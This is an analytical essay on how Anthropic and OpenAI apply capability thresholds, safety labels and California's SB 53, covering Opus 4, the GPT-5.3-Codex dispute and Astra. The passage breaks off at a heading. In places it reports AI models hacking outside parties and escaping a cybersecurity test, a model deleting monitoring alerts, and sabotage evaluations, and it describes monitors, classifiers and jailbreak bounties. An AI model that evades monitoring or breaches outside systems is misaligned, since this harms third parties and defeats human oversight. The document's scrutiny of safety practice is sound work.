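*Claude 4*, a technical primer that summarises the system card, reports that the control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of 13 points. The ratio was 2.53, below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the limit of acceptable risk. With Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, the ratio was 1.70.

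Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the line of 2.8, but this is weak reassurance because the margins of error are wide. A margin of 13 points is 52% of the control group's score and 21% of the other group's. If the errors are independent, they combine to roughly 56% of the ratio, while 2.8 is only 11% above 2.53. Ignoring all other evidence, the chance that the true ratio exceeded 2.8 is about 43% if the margins are standard errors and about 36% if they are 95% confidence intervals.

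Anthropic had set thresholds for several other biology tests as well.

| Test | Threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial | 2.8 times the control score | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| 33 questions on bioweapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | A viable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
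| Four laboratory-biology tasks | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Approaching human level |

In this table, Opus 4 passed only the threshold for virology questions with images. That result can't explain the change of level, because the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had passed the same threshold and stayed at ASL-2. The laboratory-biology threshold also used the strict aggregation rule from the worked example, so the test raised concern only if all four results were high.

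Other evidence showed a clearer difference between Opus 4 and earlier models. On two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72, compared with 0.55 and 0.64 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic said these results increased its concern. Some outside red-teamers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that both new models still made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

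Anthropic could have argued from these results that Opus 4 had not reached CBRN-3. Instead it required proof that the model had not, which is a sensible way to treat a threshold for mass-casualty weapons. The company also had less reason than usual to argue for the lower level. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to build stronger safeguards for its next most advanced model whether or not they proved necessary. They were ready by May, so accepting ASL-3 would not delay the launch.

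Anthropic also had to rule out ASL-4, and some of its evidence compared Opus 4 with the previous model instead of with a fixed standard. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on a set of "creative biology" questions, and Sonnet 3.7 had averaged 0.41. Anthropic took the similarity as weak evidence against a large increase in capability. Researchers at SecureBio, which wrote the questions, expected human experts to score about 10%. Anthropic acknowledged that such comparisons can have a "frog-boiling effect". If each model only has to resemble the last one, small gains can add up to a dangerous capability without any single comparison revealing it.

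Some of the coverage dropped the precautionary wording. The subheading of Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* described Opus 4 as "a model it classified as risky", though the article itself explained that Anthropic had not reached a definite conclusion.

### What ASL-3 changed at release

Anthropic gave Opus 4 classifiers, separate language models that monitor its inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous material. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work reliably on any question. An attacker would need many exchanges with the model over a long period to build a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once is of limited use. Anthropic didn't intend the classifiers to hide single, easily found facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. At first they covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also includes chemical,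 radiological and nuclear ones.

Slower monitoring systems look for whatever the classifiers miss, and a bounty scheme pays people who report jailbreaks. Organisations that Anthropic has vetted can get exemptions for legitimate scientific work.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access to model weights needs a physical security key, a stated reason and another person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large files, a low enough limit would give the company time to notice a theft. In its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic expected 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security, and it reported 5.2%.

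Anthropic built these substantial measures before it had shown that any model needed them, which is good evidence that a gate can force a company to act. But there is also evidence from the same few weeks that a company can adjust the gate.

### The insider footnote

On 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard had already excluded attacks by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and a revised footnote extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

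Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The term therefore covers even an engineer of average ability who has the right permissions.

Critics accused Anthropic of lowering the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. They pointed out that outsiders didn't know how many employees the exclusion covered, and that it might be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so excluding well-placed insiders may also weaken protection against the criminal groups the standard still covers. The critics suspected that Anthropic was not meeting the old standard when it found that it needed ASL-3, though they accepted that temporary measures could have kept it in compliance.

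Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" in its policy log (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that the CBRN-3 danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It thought the few employees who might be able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk. At AI R&D-4, it said, the danger was mostly that models would sabotage the company's work from inside, which doesn't depend on theft.

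The argument about weapons is reasonable if the number of employees is as small as Anthropic says. It is harder to reconcile with *Activating ASL3 protections*, which explains that stolen weights would allow the long, unmonitored exchanges at the centre of the company's threat model. Anthropic's explanation also doesn't address the timing. Anthropic promised in the same report to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

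Anthropic kept the name ASL-3 when it changed the security standard, so someone who had learned the standard from the April 2025 policy would have overestimated how well Anthropic was protecting Opus 4 a month later.

Obsolete found another way in which the label no longer matched the original policy. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give warning of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. When Opus 4 came out, the policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the warning tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said that changes go through a defined process that includes board approval. Anthropic had dropped the promise in March 2025 because, it said, capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", which is a fair point but also an argument against numbering the levels at all.

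### Ruling out an automated researcher

The AI research thresholds were harder to test, because models soon did well on the tests Anthropic had chosen to rule them out. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 difficult software problems, below the cutoff of half. On another task, removing near-duplicate lines from a file, 15 of its 46 attempts (about 33%) were good enough, above the cutoff of 20%. Anthropic concluded that the second test could no longer rule anything out. It also asked its own researchers, who all agreed that Opus 4 could not do an entry-level researcher's work.

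Staff opinion became more important as more tests saturated. When Anthropic surveyed seven researchers about Claude Sonnet 4.5, none thought it could completely replace a junior machine-learning researcher. Most of those who gave a figure estimated it made them 15 to 40% more productive, and one put the gain at about 100%.

For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic also deployed under ASL-3, the survey had a majority rule. As one critic summarised it, the result would support ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold if most respondents thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most put its effect on their productivity at less than threefold. Under such a rule, a large minority could think the model had crossed the threshold without changing the outcome.

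The survey on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is the best documented, because Anthropic gave the questions to METR. Sixteen employees took part. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

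Five of the sixteen participants initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more doubtful on reflection. It then wrote that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

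METR mainly criticised the survey's answer scale. If all sixteen employees had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior colleague, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and the survey would have looked unanimous. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. It also noted that the survey's title mentioned ASL-4, and that the key question appeared in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Based on its own randomised trials, METR doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

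The follow-ups could have biased the results toward reassurance. Anthropic gave employees with worrying answers a chance to change their minds, but not the eleven with reassuring answers, some of whom might also have misunderstood the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the employees, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this partly on its own tests and partly on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The rule-out was probably right, but the survey didn't establish it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review, which limited METR's independence, but it did not use the veto and removed nothing from the text.

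Anthropic wrote in its policy log on 10 February 2026 that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". When it launched Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. The policy would have required something close to such a report if a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold.

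Anthropic thus did much of what the higher label required without applying it. Earlier, with Opus 4, it had applied a label without finding that the model had reached the threshold. Both decisions were cautious, but someone who followed only the labels would have missed the caution in the later one.

### The third version of the policy

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. Williams and Freund explain that under the earlier versions, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3 ended that unconditional commitment.

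| Subject | Before version 3 | Since version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Pause development and deployment | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Security once AI dramatically speeds up AI research | At least ASL-4, designed to resist theft by states | Ambitious security research, with state-resistant security as a recommendation to the industry |
| Safeguards for future capabilities | Standards tied to numbered levels | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, also as a recommendation |
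| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required for models at the threshold | Maintain or improve them |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their protection. Neither promise applies if the evidence about competitors is mixed, which seems the most likely case.

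Most of the commitments that remain unconditional are ones Anthropic was already meeting. It already had ASL-3 protections, so it could promise to keep them. It had no assured way to protect its weights from the best-resourced states, and it turned that requirement into a research goal for itself and a recommendation for everyone.

Anthropic's reason was a collective-action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is plausible, although even the least careful company in a race could use it.

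Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. This objection is separate from whether the new policy is worse. Even if a pause would now be a mistake, people may have joined or supported Anthropic partly because it had promised one, and they will trust its later promises less.

In exchange, the new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must estimate the residual risk, say whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If Anthropic relies heavily on the comparison with competitors, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term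 Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable.

An outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need to judge the conclusions. METR's review of the February Risk Report wasn't required, but it shows the value of the change. The report gave METR an argument to examine instead of the yes or no that a rule-out provides, and METR found flaws in the survey that few readers of a label could have discovered.

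The policy also requires a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic can miss without having to stop. One goal was to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bounty scheme combined. The target date was January 2027, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic finished in October 2026. A public deadline can evidently produce work without a gate, though Anthropic both set this goal and judged that it had met it.

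Late in 2026 Anthropic also postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*). The company had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The delay is evidence against the claim that Anthropic would never slow down without a binding rule, but the company chose when to delay and for how long. Amodei himself has called for regulators with the power to block releases.

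### CB-1, CB-2 and the current thresholds

Version 3 kept "ASL" only as a name for safeguards that Anthropic already uses. Anthropic's newer system cards use the labels CB-1 and CB-2 for capabilities in chemical and biological weapons. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, explains both. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

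Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted users can get direct access to the more permissive Mythos. Both have CB-1 capabilities, so the label doesn't distinguish them. It describes capability more clearly than the older label did, but it no longer specifies the protection.

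The definition of CB-2 has changed too. In February, the threshold for novel weapons was significant help to capable teams in causing damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic revised it in May to "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, and the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August list changes to the thresholds for both novel weapons and AI research. Requiring a model to replace scarce experts sounds more demanding than requiring it to help them significantly, though Anthropic may be right that expertise is the real obstacle.

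Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Announcements* page, and again found that the model had not reached CB-2. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on a bacteriophage problem said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

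Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it. Without an indicative threshold, the frog-boiling problem that Anthropic described in 2025 remains.

Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic's finding on AI research. Since February, the threshold had been an AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in AI capabilities overall, not researchers' productivity. A few days before the Mythos 5.2 release, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argued that, given this estimate, Anthropic could not confidently rule out having reached the threshold.

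METR's figure was for a different internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in capability, and faster research may not translate directly into faster overall progress. Even so, the estimate of 1.9 is closer to the threshold of 2 than the weapons trial's 2.53 was to 2.8, and the upper end of the estimate is well above 2. The weapons trial result helped persuade Anthropic to apply the higher label in 2025, but the closer result in 2026 did not. Anthropic doesn't seem to require equally strong evidence each time it rules a level out.

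### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Unlike CB-1, this rating is for residual risk, so it accounts for how Anthropic monitors and restricts its models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rated the risk "very low", partly because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating, and showed no new worrying properties. By 1 September, in the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic called the risk "low rather than very low", attributing the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a critic's complaint about the same incidents, in which Claude had hacked outside parties. Anthropic had sent Congress a letter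 saying the incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not evidence of misaligned goals, and later retracted it.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. In the summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), the company wrote that its assessment "remains" that the risk is low, and referred readers to the August Risk Report. This was accurate, since the rating had changed before Opus 5.5 came out. But the summary does not mention that the risk was rated "very low" in July, so a customer moving from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could be reassured by "low" and take "remains" to mean that nothing had changed.

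The increase between the Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cards came about because Anthropic had become less sure about its models in general, after incidents that happened before Opus 5.5 was released. A reader who compared only those two cards would see the increase but could easily conclude that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous than Opus 5. To learn the actual cause, they would need the Fable 5.1 card or the August Risk Report. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in November that the risk was still "low" for Mythos 5.2.

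## GPT-5.3-Codex and California's safety framework law

The ASL-3 security standard that Anthropic narrowed eight days before a launch was a voluntary promise. In January 2026, a California law began requiring AI companies to keep such promises. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it labelled High in cybersecurity as a precaution. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the new law by skipping a safeguard that the label required.

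### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models. It defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

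California law requires a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, what mitigations it applies, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or the mitigations, so a developer can write a strict framework or a lax one.

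The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This includes risks from weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks, and a model evading its developer's control. The threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

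When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the steps it took to fulfil its framework. It can do this in a system card. The developer may change the framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Only California's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework. It also violates the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. As written, that exception covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misread its own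 framework could still be liable for failing to follow it.

New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, requires frontier companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it did not apply to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws, which could displace both, but it did not propose a federal duty to have a safety framework.

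### From ChatGPT agent to GPT-5.3-Codex

In July 2025, OpenAI deployed the first system it treated as High in biology, ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The company then treated the GPT-5 models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, the same way.

The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) are mixed. Every model OpenAI compared beat the median expert score of 22.1% on questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, but all of them scored below the 42% median of 19 PhD scientists on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" the model as High, which is a weaker claim than saying it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI also counted refusals as correct answers when it compared scores with its thresholds, so training a model to refuse more often could not make it look less capable.

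OpenAI's models took longer to reach the High label in cybersecurity. In November 2025 the company judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was not yet High but expected models to cross the threshold soon. To make this judgment, it studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm. In each one, the attackers had needed to find advanced exploits, carry out an attack from start to finish, and do so consistently. OpenAI matched a test to each skill, and a model had to reach the threshold on all three before the company would consider it High.

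| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Finding and exploiting flaws | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, a set of attacks on simulated networks | End-to-end attacks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
| Reached all three thresholds | | No | Yes |

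This is the strict aggregation rule from the worked example. It makes sense here if a severe attack takes all three skills, because a model that lacks one of them can't carry out the attack alone. But the rule can make the label depend on small differences. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, and the two models differed by 3 percentage points on the consistency test, or about three of 102 attempts (34 challenges with three attempts at each).

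The Cyber Range results differ more clearly between models. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex identified a modified program running on a server, found a copy, reverse-engineered it and broke into the server. Earlier models had succeeded only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. However, a model needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass, and the simulated networks lacked the active defenders that a hardened target would have.

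Results from outside testing were less consistent. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its attempts at network-attack challenges, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex on vulnerability research, and it solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI concluded that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex was High for cybersecurity but couldn't rule it out, and applied the label. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, left out this uncertainty in a post on X, quoted by Fortune (2026), that called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

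### What the label brought into force

The High label led to substantial work to prevent misuse, which OpenAI described as months of effort across several teams. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, set up a two-stage monitoring system, and began asking customers who often made risky requests to verify their identity.

These safeguards were imperfect. On deliberately difficult examples, the second-stage monitor caught 77.8% of risky user prompts and 88.8% of risky answers. Red-teamers found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, and the UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because such jailbreaks would be hard to find and attackers would still face account monitoring and bans.

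The legal dispute was about a different safeguard, for models that OpenAI's own staff use.

### The disputed row

The relevant passage is one row of a table in the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025. The columns describe the capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards for that risk.

| Column | Entry for High in cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating end-to-end attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
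| Associated risk | The volume of attacks could upset the balance between offence and defence. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks |
| Safeguards | Security controls, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment" |

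Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to cause a High-level harm, such as a cyberattack. The phrase appears in the risk column but not in the safeguards column.

Critics say a High label in cybersecurity is enough to require protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI says the requirement applies only if the model also has long-range autonomy. It gave this interpretation in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in a later version.

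OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the column beside it. The only misalignment risk in that column involves long-range autonomy. If a model can't act alone for long, OpenAI can reasonably argue that there is no such risk to guard against.

The appendix that the row cites is harder to fit with this reading. It lists five claims a developer can make to show that a model meets the misalignment standard, and the first is that the model lacks the capability to act autonomously. A High label calls for this standard only in the cybersecurity category. If the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, developers could never use the first claim. It is more natural to read the label as triggering the requirement, and showing a lack of autonomy as one way to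 meet it.

Another passage could support either side. In a separate table of research topics, the entry for long-range autonomy lists a "potential response" of requiring a safeguards report on misalignment for any model that is High or Critical in any tracked category. Read literally, this requires a report for every High model, including those OpenAI had labelled High in biology since ChatGPT agent. But OpenAI could argue that the entry applies only to models capable of long-range autonomy, since that is its topic. The framework is somewhat ambiguous, though the critics have the better reading of the disputed row.

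### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Both readings depend on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. If it clearly lacked this ability, OpenAI could have met the critics' version of the requirement by writing a report that showed this. But OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal.

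There was evidence on each side. OpenAI itself wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work on a problem. After early attempts in one Cyber Range scenario set off too many alarms, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the security monitoring system and deleted the alerts. This shows some skill at disabling monitoring, which is what the risk column describes, but it doesn't show that the model was misaligned, because the testers had asked it to evade defences.

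Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 at sabotaging AI research when instructed to, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It cautioned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on a model's inability to do harm. However, Apollo's tasks were short, and it found low rates of covert deception. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed at all of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, which supports OpenAI's position. So does the definition of long-range autonomy, which includes deceiving people where an attack requires it.

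It is plausible that the model fell short of long-range autonomy, but OpenAI applied two standards of proof in one document. It adopted the higher label for cybersecurity because it could not rule the capability out, yet treated autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. The two capabilities also overlap. OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate end-to-end cyber operations, and a model that did this without human direction would nearly meet the definition of long-range autonomy.

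OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months. The company wrote that, because the monitoring happened after the fact, the monitoring could not prevent harm in the way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". OpenAI's critics drew much of their evidence from that statement.

### The allegation and the reply

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, made its allegation within five days of the release. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because the model's less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group added that if the wording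 was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said the model had gone through its full testing process and had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on proxy tests, a finding that its internal experts and Safety Advisory Group had confirmed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, arguing the Midas Project's side, reports that Mowshowitz and the AI safety researcher Steven Adler agreed with Calvin.

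SB 53 allows a company to amend its framework and explain why up to 30 days later. OpenAI could therefore have added "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column before the launch without legal penalty. It would have had to admit publicly that it was narrowing a requirement just as a model was about to trigger it, but it made much the same admission in the system card anyway.

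The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It is unclear whether the office pursued the matter, and no court ruling on the disputed wording is known. The law gives the Midas Project no right to sue.

The same safeguard was questioned again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment protections for internal deployment. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a multistate letter criticising it for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The letter isn't an enforcement action under SB 53. The incident involved later models, so it doesn't show whether the February release was lawful, but it makes the danger in the risk column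 look less hypothetical.

### Which framework the law enforces

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under SB 53. It describes the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's own approach, which may go beyond legal requirements. In its allegation, the Midas Project had assumed that California law required OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is undated, so it doesn't establish which text was binding on 5 February. In its reported reply to the Midas Project, OpenAI argued about what the Preparedness Framework meant and did not say that the group had relied on the wrong document.

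The choice of document matters because the legal framework commits OpenAI to less. It divides cyber risk into three tiers, and the definition of Tier 2 closely follows that of High, but no tier has its own list of safeguards. OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. A model like GPT-5.3-Codex could be in Tier 2 without OpenAI being specifically required to protect against misalignment. Loss of control has separate tiers, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory.

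If this was already the governing document in February, breaking the Preparedness Framework would not in itself have violated the duty to follow one's framework. The ban on misleading statements would still have applied, because it covers a developer's statements about managing catastrophic risk in any document. But a case under that ban would have been difficult to bring against a company that had disclosed its interpretation and the limits of its monitoring in the system card.

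Gallagher describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, which published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. According to Gallagher, that framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Gallagher is a critic of both companies, but the description closely matches OpenAI's own document.

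### What liability does to labels

A company that fears liability has a reason to avoid specific promises. An outsider can check whether a company kept a promise to "require safeguards against misalignment", but would find it hard to prove that the company failed to apply "appropriate" mitigations. The two compliance frameworks are consistent with this incentive, but they don't prove that it was the cause. OpenAI wrote its document partly to satisfy the EU's code of practice, and a company might reasonably want a stable legal text alongside a more experimental one. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to be more specific. The law firm ZwillGen advised developers that they may need to update their published protocols to be as detailed as the law requires.

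Liability can also discourage precautionary labels. OpenAI faced the accusation because it chose the more cautious label for GPT-5.3-Codex. It regarded strong scores on its three cyber tests as necessary but not sufficient for High, so it could have concluded from the same results that the model did not qualify. The misalignment requirement would then not have applied.

A company that wrongly ruled out a High label could also be breaking the law, but outsiders would find this much harder to detect because they would need to see the test results and internal discussion. SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report violations to the Attorney General.

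The fines are probably too small to have much influence. A $1 million fine is about 18 hours' revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million a year, the minimum at which these duties apply. For Anthropic, at the annual rate of nearly $20 billion that Gallagher cites, it is about 26 minutes' revenue. Companies may worry more about a lawsuit that exposes their internal documents, or a court finding that they broke a safety promise.

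The published wording let outsiders check the system card against the framework, and under SB 53 a mismatch could be a legal violation rather than just a broken promise. OpenAI had to defend its interpretation in public within days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires a company only to adopt a plan of its choice, change it when necessary, and follow it honestly.

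No amended framework yet clearly shows that liability has made a company's wording vaguer or more precise. The closest example is OpenAI's promise to clarify the autonomy condition. The clarification it described would make the text more precise while narrowing what it requires. The August 2026 rewrite of OpenAI's safety rules isn't clear evidence either. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), it followed an incident in which a model reached outside systems during internal testing, not a penalty under SB 53.

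## GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical

In February 2026 OpenAI labelled GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. In August it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for an unreleased model, Astra, but this time it did not apply the label immediately. It restricted and partly paused work on Astra for 25 days, designated the model Critical on 1 September, and released it two days later.

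### From 7 August to 3 September

OpenAI reached its conclusion on the night of 6 August, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It published the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, which included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and alert a security team that can interrupt the model.

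A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. The company's largest planned run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

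On 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra Critical and declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

### The evidence for the label

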